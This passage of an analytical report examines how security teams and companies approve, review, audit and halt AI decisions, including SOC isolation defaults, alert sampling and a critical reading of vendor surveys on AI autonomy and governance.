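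Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which the attacker used a legitimate Windows program to download malicious software onto one computer. Microsoft Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after first detecting the attack. It spent 102 seconds analyzing the alerts and choosing a response, then 26 seconds starting and completing the isolation. Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have allowed the attacker to steal credentials and gain lasting access. That is plausible, but this is one case chosen by the vendor, and nobody can know what harm a two-minute approval step would have caused.

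The protocol needs a default for when the reviewer doesn't respond in time. Sophos' *MDR threat response* describes how customers can choose one. In "Collaborate" mode, Sophos investigates but needs written authorization before it responds to a threat. Customers can tick a box that lets Sophos act anyway if it has tried to reach all their contacts by phone and nobody has acknowledged the problem. In "Authorize" mode, Sophos contains the threat and then informs the customer.

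The tick box is a sensible default for a laptop. For a hospital's medication system, the customer might prefer that Sophos take a smaller protective step and keep calling. Customers should make this choice before an attack, and the person who owns the action should sign the decision.

The action can also have a time limit. Microsoft's automatic isolation ends after a set period, and staff can end it earlier, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* also lets administrators set the duration and choose whether isolation is automatic or needs approval. A time limit keeps an employee's device from staying isolated indefinitely if staff forget the case. But it can also reconnect a machine that is still infected, so the SOC needs a reminder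 well before the isolation ends.

### What the audit trail should contain

Security Boulevard recommends recording who approved the action and the state of the system before and after it, in addition to the inputs, outputs and settings that the NIST draft covers. An AI model's written explanation cannot replace these records, because it may not match what produced the verdict.

Those records explain the software's part in a decision. Uber lost in Amsterdam for lack of evidence about the people, and a company that wants to avoid the same problem should also record:

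- who reviewed the case, and that person's training and authority
- when the request arrived, when the reviewer opened it and when they decided
- which evidence the reviewer opened beyond the AI's summary
- whether the reviewer contacted the affected person, and what they learned
- the reviewer's conclusion and reasons, especially when they disagreed with the AI
- whether a time limit expired and the default took effect
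- any later appeal or reversal

The reasons can be short. "Employee confirmed new laptop by phone" is better evidence of a real review than a paragraph copied from the model's output. A four-second decision to isolate a server is a warning sign, though four seconds may be enough for an obvious phishing email.

For organizations new to threat detection, the Australian guidance suggests keeping administrative and security logs for at least a year, and logs that only provide context for 90 days. The one-year period is twice the EU AI Act's six-month minimum. The guidance also recommends sending original logs to a separate repository before the SIEM processes them, because processing can damage their integrity. If the SOC keeps only the processed version, it may be unable to show what data the AI received.

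### Letting people appeal

ISC2's summary gives the example of an AI tool that wrongly isolates a user's login and alerts the security team, and perhaps others, to suspicious activity under that person's name. Unlocking the account does not repair the damage to the employee's reputation. The appeal process should also include correcting the record and telling everyone who received the original alert that it was wrong.

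Miami University's *Remove from a personal computer / Viruses and Malware* (2017), a help page for people whose computers the university has blocked from its network, explains how to regain access. The owner removes the malware, saves the scan logs as proof, and sends them in reply to the email announcing the block. The security team then checks the device and lifts the block within two business days. The list of required evidence and the deadline are useful because the owner knows what to do and how long to wait.

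This procedure fits a real infection better than a false positive. Someone whose computer was never infected has no malware to remove and needs a way to dispute the detection. A company would also need a faster process for employees who cannot work without access. They should be able to appeal by phone, since they may have lost their email. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal. The help desk has to verify the caller's identity carefully, because an intruder locked out of a stolen account could call too.

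### Sampling closed alerts

Prior approval and appeals don't catch attacks the AI has dismissed, so the SOC has to look for those separately. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how the security company Expel samples its analysts' work every day. Expel uses ISO 2859-1, a manufacturing standard that sets a sample size for each batch. It picks 20 alerts at random from about 500 a day, and an inspector reviews them with a check sheet. If the sample has more than four defects, the day's work fails.

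Expel uses the results to improve its process. When inspectors noticed that analysts were investigating Amazon cloud alerts in different ways, the company automated that work. But a sample of 20 is a weak test for serious errors. If each defect is a mishandled alert and a sample can pass with four, a team could mishandle 10% of its alerts and still pass about 96% of the time.

Wirespeed sets a much stricter limit for the worst kind of mistake, which is failing to escalate a detection to a client when it should have. If the sample contains even one such mistake, the entire batch fails and staff manually review every detection in it.

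Other companies check a larger share. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, reports that human analysts evaluate a random 5% of all alerts that the company's AI system processes. PwC says teams usually sample about 10% of closed tickets, and it offers an AI agent that reviews every one. People should sample that agent's work as well, since it may make the same errors as the first model.

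The approval formula can help a SOC decide which alerts to review. In the earlier example with 10,000 alerts, about one in 20,000 of the alerts the AI did not flag was a real attack. Suppose a missed attack costs $100,000 and the other numbers stay the same, except that a delay in closing a harmless alert costs nothing. Reviewing a closed alert then costs $50 and saves about $4 on average. In a group of alerts where missed attacks are 20 times as common, perhaps those involving administrators' accounts, each review saves about $82 on average. The SOC could review all of that group and a small random sample of the rest. It needs the sample because its guess about where missed attacks are more common may be wrong.

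### Revising the settings

ISC2's summary notes that organizations commonly configure AI security tools before and during deployment but adjust them far less often once they are in use. Zeltser's matrix addresses this by giving every grant of autonomy an expiry date. A row can also list events that reopen the decision early, such as an agent removing two legitimate messages in a quarter or a significant change to its model. A model change matters because the autonomy was granted based on how the agent performed with the old model.

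*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a published set of rules, similarly calls for regular reviews, such as every quarter, and an immediate review after any automated action that has an unintended negative effect.

An agent's record is good evidence of its accuracy only if it covers enough decisions. At the usual 95% confidence level, an agent that has made 100 decisions without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%. It would need about 300 decisions without a mistake to support a claim of 99% accuracy. For a rare action such as isolating a payment server, a company may never collect that many real cases.

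Tests can supply some of them. Microsoft validates its detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely. A SOC can similarly have a new tool spend a month recording what it would have done, then compare those decisions with what its analysts did. The Australian guidance recommends repeating exercises with well-known attack methods to track improvement, and occasionally testing new ones. These exercises can also include harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as an administrator updating many servers at night, to see whether the tool tries to shut it down and whether the reviewer stops the tool.

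## Surveys of security teams: how much AI may do without approval

Most security teams report that a person approves their AI's actions before they take effect, but far fewer report having clear rules for this. In the largest survey discussed here, 14% of respondents said AI could act alone in their SOC. Estimates of the share of alerts that go uninvestigated range from 28% to 63% across other surveys. Nearly all these surveys come from companies that sell security products or advice, and the questions differ enough that similar percentages can mean different things.

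### Acting alone or with approval

*The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is a report by Darktrace, which sells AI for detecting and stopping attacks. Darktrace and a partner, AimPoint Group, surveyed 1,540 security professionals in 14 countries online in October and November 2025. Each respondent chose one answer to describe the "level of AI autonomy in your SOC today".

| Answer | Everyone | CISOs | Threat analysts |
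|---|---|---|---|
| High: AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 9% |
| Medium: AI can act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| Low: AI only recommends | 13% | 5% | 27% |
| No role for AI, or not sure | 3% | 2% | 6% |

Most respondents were executives, managers or team leads, and only 8% were operators, analysts or incident responders, so the overall figures mainly reflect what managers believe. Darktrace suggests that leaders overestimate how advanced their tools are and practitioners are more realistic. That is plausible, but the two groups' answers may also differ because they work at different companies or because analysts are unaware of automatic responses that another team configured.

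Each respondent gave one answer for a whole SOC. If a tool isolates laptops by itself but waits for approval on servers, "high" fits because that option covers "some" remediation, but a cautious manager might choose "medium". The question also focuses on actions, so a team whose AI closes thousands of alerts as harmless could reasonably choose "medium" if a person approves every lockout.

In a later commentary, Darktrace said that 86% of respondents do not allow AI to take even small remediation actions without human oversight. That figure is the share who did not choose "high", including people who were unsure. The answer options did not mention small actions.

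Darktrace also found that 74% of respondents were limiting AI's autonomy until its explanations improved, although 89% said they had good visibility into the reasoning behind its outputs. If everyone answered both questions, at least 63% agreed with both statements. These respondents may find the explanations good enough for checking a recommendation but not for letting software act alone. The statement about limiting autonomy also combines a practice with a reason for it, so a team that requires approval because outages are expensive, and not because the AI is hard to understand, cannot answer it accurately.

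*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports more autonomy. The survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners was conducted for Prophet Security, which sells an AI system that investigates alerts, and was published in August 2026. Thirty percent of respondents let AI carry out low-risk actions automatically, and another 13% also let it carry out medium-risk actions. Another 44% had AI recommend actions for a person to carry out, and the remaining 13% limited it to read-only triage.

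Prophet's combined 43% may be closer to Darktrace's 14% than it looks. Only 40% of Prophet's respondents were running AI in their SOC, and if only those respondents answered the question about autonomy, the 43% is about 17% of the whole sample. Prophet's survey also included an answer about low-risk actions, which a cautious team could choose more comfortably than "high" autonomy.

Kohgadai also asked how teams check the AI's verdicts, which few other surveys do. Among AI users, 57% required a person to review every verdict before closing the alert, 40% had senior analysts spot-check a sample, and 5% had no formal process. Respondents could give several answers, so some teams do both kinds of review. These figures come from only about 100 AI users and measure what teams require rather than how carefully anyone reviews.

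### Rules, requirements and preferences

The consulting firm EY reported the highest figure for human involvement. In its *AI in Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 85% of the leaders surveyed said their organizations had "mandatory human-in-the-loop requirements for all critical security decisions". The online survey ran from December 2025 to January 8, 2026, and covered 500 US employees at director level or above, all at organizations with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

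How EY's result compares with Darktrace's depends largely on the word "critical", which EY does not define. A company could count shutting down a payment system as critical, but not locking out an employee, and probably not closing an alert. That company could be in both EY's 85% and the 14% in Darktrace's survey who let AI act alone. The two results are therefore compatible, though neither confirms the other.

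EY also reported that 23% of leaders said AI agents already largely run identity and access management, the work of deciding who can log in to what. These systems can lock people out, and a company's mandatory review may not cover lockouts if the company does not classify them as critical.

Cyware (2026), which sells software for sharing and acting on threat information, polled just over 100 people from businesses, government agencies and service providers at RSA Conference 2026, a security industry event. Seventy-seven percent preferred AI tools that put analyst oversight and control ahead of fully independent action. The poll measured product preferences and doesn't show whether respondents' employers review AI decisions. Cyware's headline presented the preference as an "urgent need" for controlled AI agents.

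Cyware also reports that 88% of organizations had guardrails or governance policies for AI security tools or were putting them in place. According to *What Security Professionals at RSAC2026 Told Us About AI and Threat Intelligence* (Vandenberg, 2026), about 32% had clearly defined policies and 56% were still developing them. Most of the 88% therefore had no finished rules for a reviewer to follow.

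SANS found a similar level of formal governance. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers 536 IT and security professionals, all from organizations that were using AI or planning to, and a separate group of 57 senior security executives. When asked how their organization approached AI risk management, 36% of practitioners and 50% of executives said it had a formal program. The security company Backslash sponsored the survey, and Bromiley works at Prophet Security.

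Bromiley calls the 14-point gap a real difference in perception because both groups answered the same question. However, with only 57 executives, chance could produce a gap almost that large. Some executives also said they had a formal program while describing their governance policies as early-stage, so the word "formal" may not mean much. A formal program also does not necessarily require anyone to review a particular AI decision.

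EY's governance results are harder to reconcile with these. Virtually all its respondents said they had an AI governance framework for cybersecurity. Twenty percent had fully optimized it and embedded it in the organization's culture, 26% had fully rolled it out, and 51% had put it into key processes. EY surveyed senior leaders at large companies, who are more likely to have such a framework and to know about it, but Bromiley's executives are also senior, and half of them did not report a formal program. Either the two samples differ a great deal or many of the frameworks reported to EY would not count as formal programs.

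### How to judge a sponsored survey

Sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers to publicize. In Cyware's poll, 77% of respondents preferred AI agents under analyst control, and Cyware presents the poll alongside a product that promises them. Darktrace found that most teams require approval, then argued that approval delays responses and could recreate the backlogs AI is meant to clear, while letting AI act without it can free analysts' time. Darktrace may be right, but its survey measured how common approval is and did not measure its effect on delays or workload.

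Kohgadai reports that 22% of AI users said the AI's verdicts matched an experienced analyst's conclusion only 50% to 69% of the time. This result deserves somewhat more trust because it is awkward for the sponsor, Prophet, which sells AI verdicts. It is still the users' estimate, and measured accuracy, covered later with the trials, may differ.

A survey's sample size sets a minimum uncertainty for its results. For a random sample of n people in which a share p gives a particular answer, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is 3 percentage points for EY's 85%, 8 for Cyware's 77%, and 13 for the 50% of executives in the SANS survey with a formal program.

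The margin-of-error formula accounts only for chance variation in random samples, and these samples are rarely random. Cyware surveyed attendees at a security conference, who are probably more enthusiastic than average about new tools. EY recruited 30 or 50 people from each of 12 industries and weighted the industries equally, so private equity influenced the total as much as healthcare did. Surveying more people in the same way would shrink the margin of error but would not correct these problems.

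The wording of a result can also change between the survey, the press release, and the news. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 IT and security practitioners in North America for Crogl, which sells AI agents for security operations. According to Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026), 52% said human analysts were highly effective as the final line of defense in a SOC that uses AI. In response to another question, 44% said AI in the SOC was highly effective in reducing threats.

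CIO Dive reported that 52% believed analysts "remain the most effective last line of defense", compared with 44% for AI on its own. This treats two separate ratings as a choice between analysts and AI, but a respondent could have rated both as highly effective. Being a last line of defense is also a different job from reducing threats. Crogl's chief executive drew the same conclusion as CIO Dive, which suits a company that describes its product as helping analysts rather than replacing them.

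### How many teams use AI in production

The latest adoption figures come from the AI security company Dropzone. On November 11, Kelly (2026) reported in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* that 39% of Dropzone's respondents used AI in full production, for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and that the same share used it for autonomous investigations. A person can still make the decision at the end of an autonomous investigation, so the second figure does not measure how many teams let AI close alerts or lock accounts.

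Higher figures from other surveys are mostly for looser kinds of use. SANS also runs a yearly survey of SOCs. The latest report, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), is based on 444 responses from people in security monitoring or operations. Seventy-nine percent used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow.

Bromiley's data give a similar estimate. Seventy-eight percent of practitioners used AI in their security strategy. Of these, 27% described their deployment as mature production, 11% as mission-critical and 7% as fully autonomous, meaning that AI operates with very little oversight. These three groups make up about 35% of the whole sample. Judging by the 2026 surveys, between a third and two-fifths of teams probably relied on AI as an established part of their work, and about twice as many used it in some way.

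In EY's survey of large companies, 95% of leaders said they were deploying AI in security operations, but 67% were still experimenting with it or exploring a strategy. Much of the difference from Dropzone's 39% comes from counting pilots as deployment.

Among Crowley's respondents, 43% use AI outside a defined workflow. Bromiley similarly found that 39% of organizations used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy. An analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot and reads the answer is "in the loop", but the organization may have no record of the question, the answer or its influence on the verdict.

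Forecasts need more caution than reports of current use. The leaders EY surveyed expected agents to largely run the detection of advanced, long-running attacks at 62% of organizations within two years, up from 30%. Crowley found that for three years in a row, more SOCs planned to move to cloud-based services than did so. Agents may spread faster than cloud services did, but a plan to adopt them is weak evidence that adoption will happen on schedule.

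### Errors and the checks for them

In Bromiley's survey, the share of practitioners who saw significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. The most common problems were false alarms, trouble recognizing new threats, and confident but wrong output. Active use of AI rose from 50% to 78% over the same period, so the increase does not show that AI got worse. If both sets of percentages cover everyone surveyed and only users reported problems, the share of users with problems fell from 90% to about 81%.

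A more specific question was how many times in the past 12 months an AI security tool had given guidance "that led your team in the wrong direction". Thirty-two percent said never, 23% said one to five times, and 9% said more than 20. These counts are weak evidence of accuracy without the number of times each team used the tool. A tool that misleads a team 20 times in 100,000 alerts is more accurate than one that does so five times in 50. Teams can also count only the errors they notice, so a team that never reviews closed alerts may answer "never" even if the tool has misled it.

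The research firm Omdia surveyed 500 security professionals for the security company Rapid7 in February and March 2026. Rapid7 (2026) reports that 97% of them were positive about AI's results. This is compatible with the earlier finding, though the two seem to conflict. A tool that saves hours every day can also make serious mistakes, and many respondents would probably agree that AI does both.

Practitioners' trust in AI depends on the task. In Bromiley's survey, 49% of respondents expressed confidence in AI to classify threats without human interaction, 37% to triage alerts, and 30% to confirm that a threat was real. Respondents ticked every task that applied, so the survey did not measure how strong their confidence was. Still, the difference between tasks suggests that a single approval rule for all AI decisions would not match how practitioners see the risk. Bromiley told Help Net Security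 that analysts should learn how a tool fails and verify its output "in proportion to what being wrong costs you".

To check whether the AI worked, 52% of practitioners ran periodic reviews, 49% examined incidents afterward, and 41% ran AI analyses in parallel with traditional systems. Only 25% tracked recall (the share of threats caught), while 45% tracked the time and money the AI saved. If a team measures savings but not recall, an AI model that wrongly closes alerts would look successful, at least until one of those alerts turned into an incident.

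### Alerts that nobody investigates

Ponemon's respondents reported an average of 4,330 alerts a day, of which their organizations "detected and investigated" 37%. Kelly reports that, in Dropzone's survey, 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated and only 2% of organizations fully investigate every alert. Vectra AI, another security vendor, surveyed 1,450 people worldwide and found that 63% of alerts went unaddressed (TechIntelPro, *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap*, 2026). Prophet's figures are much lower, even in the earlier survey of nearly 300 people (Kohgadai, *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*, 2025).

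| Survey | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 | 4,330 on average | 63% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 2,992 on average | 63% ("unaddressed") |
| Prophet, 2025 | 960 on average | 40% |
| Prophet, 2026 | Nearly 1,000 on average; median about 100 | 28% on average; median 22% |

The matching 63% figures from Ponemon and Vectra may be a coincidence, since an analyst could address an alert without investigating it, for example by closing it as a duplicate. Vendors and respondents may also count alerts at different stages. A company that counts every notice from every tool will report many more alerts than one that counts only those left after filtering.

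The way a survey calculates its averages can make an even bigger difference. Suppose nine companies receive 100 alerts a day each and leave 10% uninvestigated, while a tenth receives 9,100 and leaves 70%. The mean is 1,000 alerts a day and the median is 100, much like Prophet's 2026 results. The average company leaves 16% of its alerts uninvestigated, but 65% of all alerts across the ten companies go uninvestigated. Kohgadai's 28% is an average across organizations, so the share of all alerts that go uninvestigated could be much higher.

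It is also unclear what Ponemon's respondents mean by "investigated". An average of seven staff handle the alerts, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). Thirty-seven percent of 4,330 is about 1,600 alerts, or 229 per person. If all seven work an eight-hour day and do nothing else, they have about two minutes for each alert. In Prophet's survey, a thorough investigation took a median of about 45 minutes. At that pace, 1,600 investigations would require 150 analysts.

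Dividing one average by another gives only a rough estimate, especially when a few large companies raise the average number of alerts. But the gap is so wide that many of Ponemon's "investigated" alerts must have received only a glance or an automated check. By contrast, a company with Prophet's median of 100 alerts would need about seven analysts to investigate 78 of them for 45 minutes each.

A SOC can also raise the percentage of alerts it investigates without investigating any more of them. Forty percent of Prophet's respondents had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. Turning off a rule removes its alerts from the total, so the percentage rises even though the SOC sees less of what is happening on its network.

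Many uninvestigated alerts would have turned out to be harmless. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) uses data from classified alerts rather than opinions. Alerts related to the use of AI rose 685% between February and June 2026. About 94% were noise and 5.8% were genuine security risks. These figures cover only one type of alert, and a genuine risk is not necessarily an attack in progress.

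The danger of leaving alerts uninvestigated depends heavily on what share of them are genuine. The average organization in Ponemon's survey leaves about 2,700 alerts a day uninvestigated. If 5.8% of them were genuine risks, it would miss more than 150 a day. If only 0.01% were real attacks, the rate in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, it would miss about one every four days. Sixty percent of Prophet's respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved serious, meaning that it created a risk of exposed customer data, system downtime or business disruption. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) says such alerts became material incidents, which is a stronger claim, because a risk of harm does not always lead to actual harm.

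### What review can mean when most alerts stay closed

Reviewing every verdict, as 57% of Prophet's AI users do, may be realistic. If a review takes five minutes, an organization with 100 alerts a day needs about eight hours of work, or one analyst. One with 4,330 alerts a day needs 361 hours, or 45 analysts. A staff of seven, Ponemon's figure, could spend only 47 seconds on each of those 4,330 alerts.

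A large SOC that promises to review every AI verdict therefore has to limit how many alerts its AI handles, hire many more people or accept very quick approvals. That promise is much less reassuring if the AI handles only a third of the alerts and nobody looks at the rest.

If no analyst would otherwise open an alert, an unreviewed AI verdict on it doesn't replace an analyst's judgment. Even an imperfect model could help by finding some of the attacks among these alerts and sending them to a person. Requiring human approval before every closure could leave the organization less protected, because the alerts would go unread again. This argument does not extend to lockouts or server isolation, because a wrong lockout harms an innocent employee and leaving an alert unopened does not.

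An investigator may later skip an alert that the AI marked "benign" because it looks settled, whereas an unopened alert is visibly unfinished work. The SOC should record whether a person reviewed the verdict, the AI closed the alert alone, or nobody examined it. It should also record which software ranked the alerts, because a low priority score can mean that nobody will open an alert. None of the surveys count that score as an AI decision needing approval.

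Researchers could write better survey questions around the same records. They could ask what happened to an organization's last 1,000 alerts, rather than whether it keeps people in the loop: how many a person examined, how many the AI closed alone, how many nobody opened, and how often a reviewer changed the AI's verdict. Respondents could answer from their logs, so a CISO and an analyst at the same company should give the same answer.

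## Surveys of companies at large: who approves AI decisions

Companies also use AI to answer customers, pay invoices and change software, and respondents to surveys of this wider use report less prior approval than security teams do. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI actions in advance. In Darktrace's survey of security professionals, 70% said AI acts in their security operations center (SOC) with human approval. The wider surveys cover far more than security decisions, but they are relevant here because a SOC works under the same executives and policies as the rest of the company.

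### What ISACA's respondents reported

ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and related fields, and published the first results in March.

| How people oversee AI actions | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| They approve most actions before execution | 36% |
| They review selected decisions or patterns afterward | 26% |
| They step in only when alerted to a possible problem | 11% |
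| Respondent does not know | 20% |

These shares add up to 93%. The other 7% could include companies where nobody oversees AI at all.

ISACA concluded that much AI activity appears to happen without human oversight. But review after the fact is also oversight, so at least 62% of respondents described some regular human check. ISACA (2026) reported similar figures (40% and 26%) in a separate release about its 681 European respondents and said that, on the surface, they offered "some reassurance".

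The question measures the share of AI actions that people approve, regardless of how important each action is. Suppose a company's AI drafts 1,000 emails a day, which staff read before sending, and also refunds 50 customers automatically. An employee could truthfully say that people approve most AI actions, even though nobody checks the refunds.

Some of the 20% who did not know may have had no reason to learn how another department supervises its AI. The answer is still worrying because the group includes auditors, and an auditor who doesn't know how people oversee the company's AI has probably not checked.

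### Who owns a decision, and who can stop the system

ISACA also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error. Twenty-eight percent of respondents named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the CISO, while 20% did not know. Respondents may have named different roles because their companies assign the responsibility differently, or because people at the same company disagree about who holds it. The second would be a problem, but a poll of individuals cannot detect it.

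The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers, and 37% said AI had confused who owns a decision, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. This can happen at the top of a company, as it did with Camilotti's board and CISO, who each thought someone else was handling the risk. Lower down, a clerk who clicks "approve" on a payment may assume that the software has already checked it.

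In an HFS Research survey of more than 500 senior executives at very large companies, 80% considered accountability unclear when an outside partner makes a wrong decision, according to Financial IT's *Altimetrik & HFS Research Reveals the World’s Largest Businesses Show Worrying Lack*. A company that outsources its SOC could face the same uncertainty after a wrongful lockout.

Whoever is responsible also needs a way to stop the system. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. Thirty-two percent thought they could do so within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. An agent that takes ten actions a minute would take 600 in an hour. The delay matters most where people review decisions afterward, because the same error can recur until someone halts the system.

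Stopping an AI system requires authority as well as the technical means. Quinn reports that in EY's poll of 500 technology-sector leaders, only half of companies let their ethics and governance leaders halt unsafe AI projects.

### AI that acts without routine review

The Vanson Bourne survey also suggests that many large companies let AI systems act without routine review. All respondents worked at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five types of AI, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The share was highest for chatbots and virtual agents and lowest for standalone tools that generate text or code.

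These results are compatible with ISACA's 36% because Vanson Bourne's respondents described what their own teams' systems can do, while ISACA's described how people oversee most actions across an organization. Vanson Bourne's totals also combine two very different levels of freedom, so a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours would count the same as a system that settles insurance claims from start to finish. One of the five types, robotic process automation, often just repeats fixed steps such as copying data between programs, and companies were running such software unattended long before today's AI models.

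Eighty-seven percent of respondents said AI projects need faster authorization, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. Pogorelec concludes that the people pushing for faster sign-off do not trust the process. They may also want it to be both quicker and better. For example, a company could approve a meeting scheduler the same day and use the time saved to examine a payment agent.

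Human involvement can also weaken without any change in policy. Forty-five percent of Vanson Bourne's respondents believed that people at their company use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable.

### A fall from 75% to 56% in one month

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked readers and panel members whether their organizations let AI agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests but no human review, or planned to within a year. CrowdStrike similarly released its faulty update after an automated check. The share that allowed or planned to allow such changes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, according to Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*.

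| Answer | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or plan changes without human review | 75% | 56% |
| Same answer, among final purchasing decision-makers | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's evaluation tools | 31% | 59% |
| Expect spending on human review to grow most | 31% | 30% |

Sixteen percent of the August survey's 140 respondents worked at organizations that did not deploy autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on about 118 people. That figure combines the 32% whose organizations already allowed some unreviewed changes and the 24% whose organizations were building toward them.

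Chance alone probably does not explain the drop of 19 percentage points. If July's figure came from a group of the same size, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two months would be about 12 points. Even if only 50 people had answered in July, the margin would be about 15.

However, those margins assume random samples, and VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups. Other answers also changed faster than companies usually do. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools nearly doubled in a month, and the share of organizations that fully trusted automated tests had nearly tripled between June and July, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. The rise in OpenAI use more likely came from surveying more OpenAI customers in August than from companies adopting new testing software within a month.

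Plumb considers whether the respondents' seniority could explain the fall. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 53% of the August group, up from 44% in July. But in both months they were more willing than the average respondent to let agents act without review, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. Other differences between the groups, such as company size or industry, could still explain the fall.

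In an earlier survey in the series, from June, two-thirds of respondents allowed or were working toward unreviewed changes, according to Machine Learning Times. The share therefore rose before it fell, which also makes a steady trend less likely. The average of the three results, about 66%, is a safer estimate for VentureBeat's audience than any single month, although the June figure may include organizations without agents. The August result alone is weak evidence that companies are returning to human approval.

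Different wording can change the result even more. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) describes a survey by Caylent, a cloud services company, in which 98% of enterprise leaders said they would let agents change live systems autonomously "under specific conditions". A leader who wanted human approval for everything except trivial changes could be among that 98%.

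### What companies reserve for people

A July 2026 survey by Zapier, which sells automation software with a human approval feature, covered 518 US executives at companies with an AI governance policy. *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (Gillespie, 2026) reports that 26% said people at their company approve every AI action that is feasible to review, and 29% said people approve most actions. Another 30% said people intervene only in high-stakes actions, and 15% said AI tasks run without human approval.

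Altogether, 55% of Zapier's respondents said people approve most or all AI actions, compared with 36% of ISACA's. Differences between the samples probably explain part of the gap. Zapier excluded companies without a governance policy, while only 38% of ISACA's respondents reported a formal AI policy. Zapier also surveyed executives who knew about their company's AI decisions, so its sample had no large group who didn't know how actions were approved.

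In Zapier's survey, 66% of respondents said their company uses regulatory or compliance requirements to decide which actions need approval, 52% said it considers whether someone can undo the action, and 49% said it considers the action's dollar value or business impact.

Sixty percent of survey respondents were comfortable with AI approving a budget item under $1,000 without telling them first, compared with 79% who would let it update a customer record. The 60% figure seems to contradict Gillespie's statement that most executives want a person involved once AI touches the budget, at least for small sums.

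Results from 451 Research, a technology research group within S&P Global, also show that companies do not reserve every financial decision for people. Roy (2026) reports that financial transactions were the decisions companies most often automated end to end, at 36%. Only 22% of organizations had fully automated "decision optimization", in which software chooses the best option within limits such as a budget. The two figures must cover different companies or different kinds of automation, because otherwise every company that fully automates its transactions would count toward both.

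Roy argues that routine decisions are safe to automate if they are low-risk and easy to correct, but that people should judge decisions affecting someone's rights, livelihood or health. Roy places security incident investigations between the two, as work that companies can partly automate. This is Roy's advice and does not show how many companies follow it. The survey found that only 17% of companies fully trusted their own AI's predictions, down from 25% in 2023.

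Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, asked survey respondents which AI-driven actions must run under central control. The most common answer was security or access control changes, chosen by 58%, compared with 52% for work that affects finances or revenue and 37% for customer service (Twing, 2026, *From Outcomes to Authority*). Central control may come from another program rather than a person, so the 58% does not measure human approval.

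### Policies that companies bypass

A company can have an approval policy that its staff do not always follow. EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives in September and described the results as an "AI governance gap". *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% of the 202 decision-makers surveyed, all at large US public companies, said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% said their organization had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline.

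One rushed launch would be enough for a "yes", so this figure does not show what share of projects bypass company rules, or how often someone skipped the review of a particular AI decision. Zapier surveyed 548 executives at companies with at least 500 workers, and nearly four in five said their employees work around governance processes to deploy or change AI workflows faster.

EY (2026) found in a March 2026 poll of technology companies that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. In the September survey, 26% of respondents said their organization could not detect unauthorized AI agents in its systems. Employees at such organizations cannot know what share of AI actions people approve, so their answers to a poll like ISACA's may cover only the agents they know about.

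Formal assurance reviews of AI deployments seem useful when companies conduct them. Neely reports that 92% of organizations that did so found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. Like the validation GAO describes, these reviews do not replace a check on each lockout or payment.

### How often people correct or reverse AI

Twing reports that more than three-quarters of organizations that had deployed AI automation needed some human correction or rollback of its actions. Enterprise DNA's *EMA* (2026), which says EMA surveyed 336 IT professionals, presents the result as 75% of enterprises having had to override AI decisions. That wording is too broad because the original finding covers only organizations that had deployed AI automation and counts occasional adjustments as well as full reversals.

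It gives no error rate, and neither do the counts of misleading guidance in the SANS survey. But one respondent from the finance industry said that human verification before execution had kept rollbacks in production under 5%. At that rate, 10,000 AI changes could still lead to nearly 500 rollbacks.

About 30% of respondents said AI processes frequently or very frequently finished successfully but produced a wrong or unintended outcome. This figure appears to come from 152 of the 336 people surveyed. Twing divides respondents by how often they saw wrong outcomes into groups of 30, 77 and 45 people, which match the published percentages. The 30% would then represent about 45 people, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points even if the sample were random.

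Organizations that had wrong outcomes most often also gave their AI more autonomy. Twing does not take this as proof that autonomy is undesirable. The groups are small, and companies may give the most autonomy to agents that do complicated work across many systems, where errors are more likely anyway.

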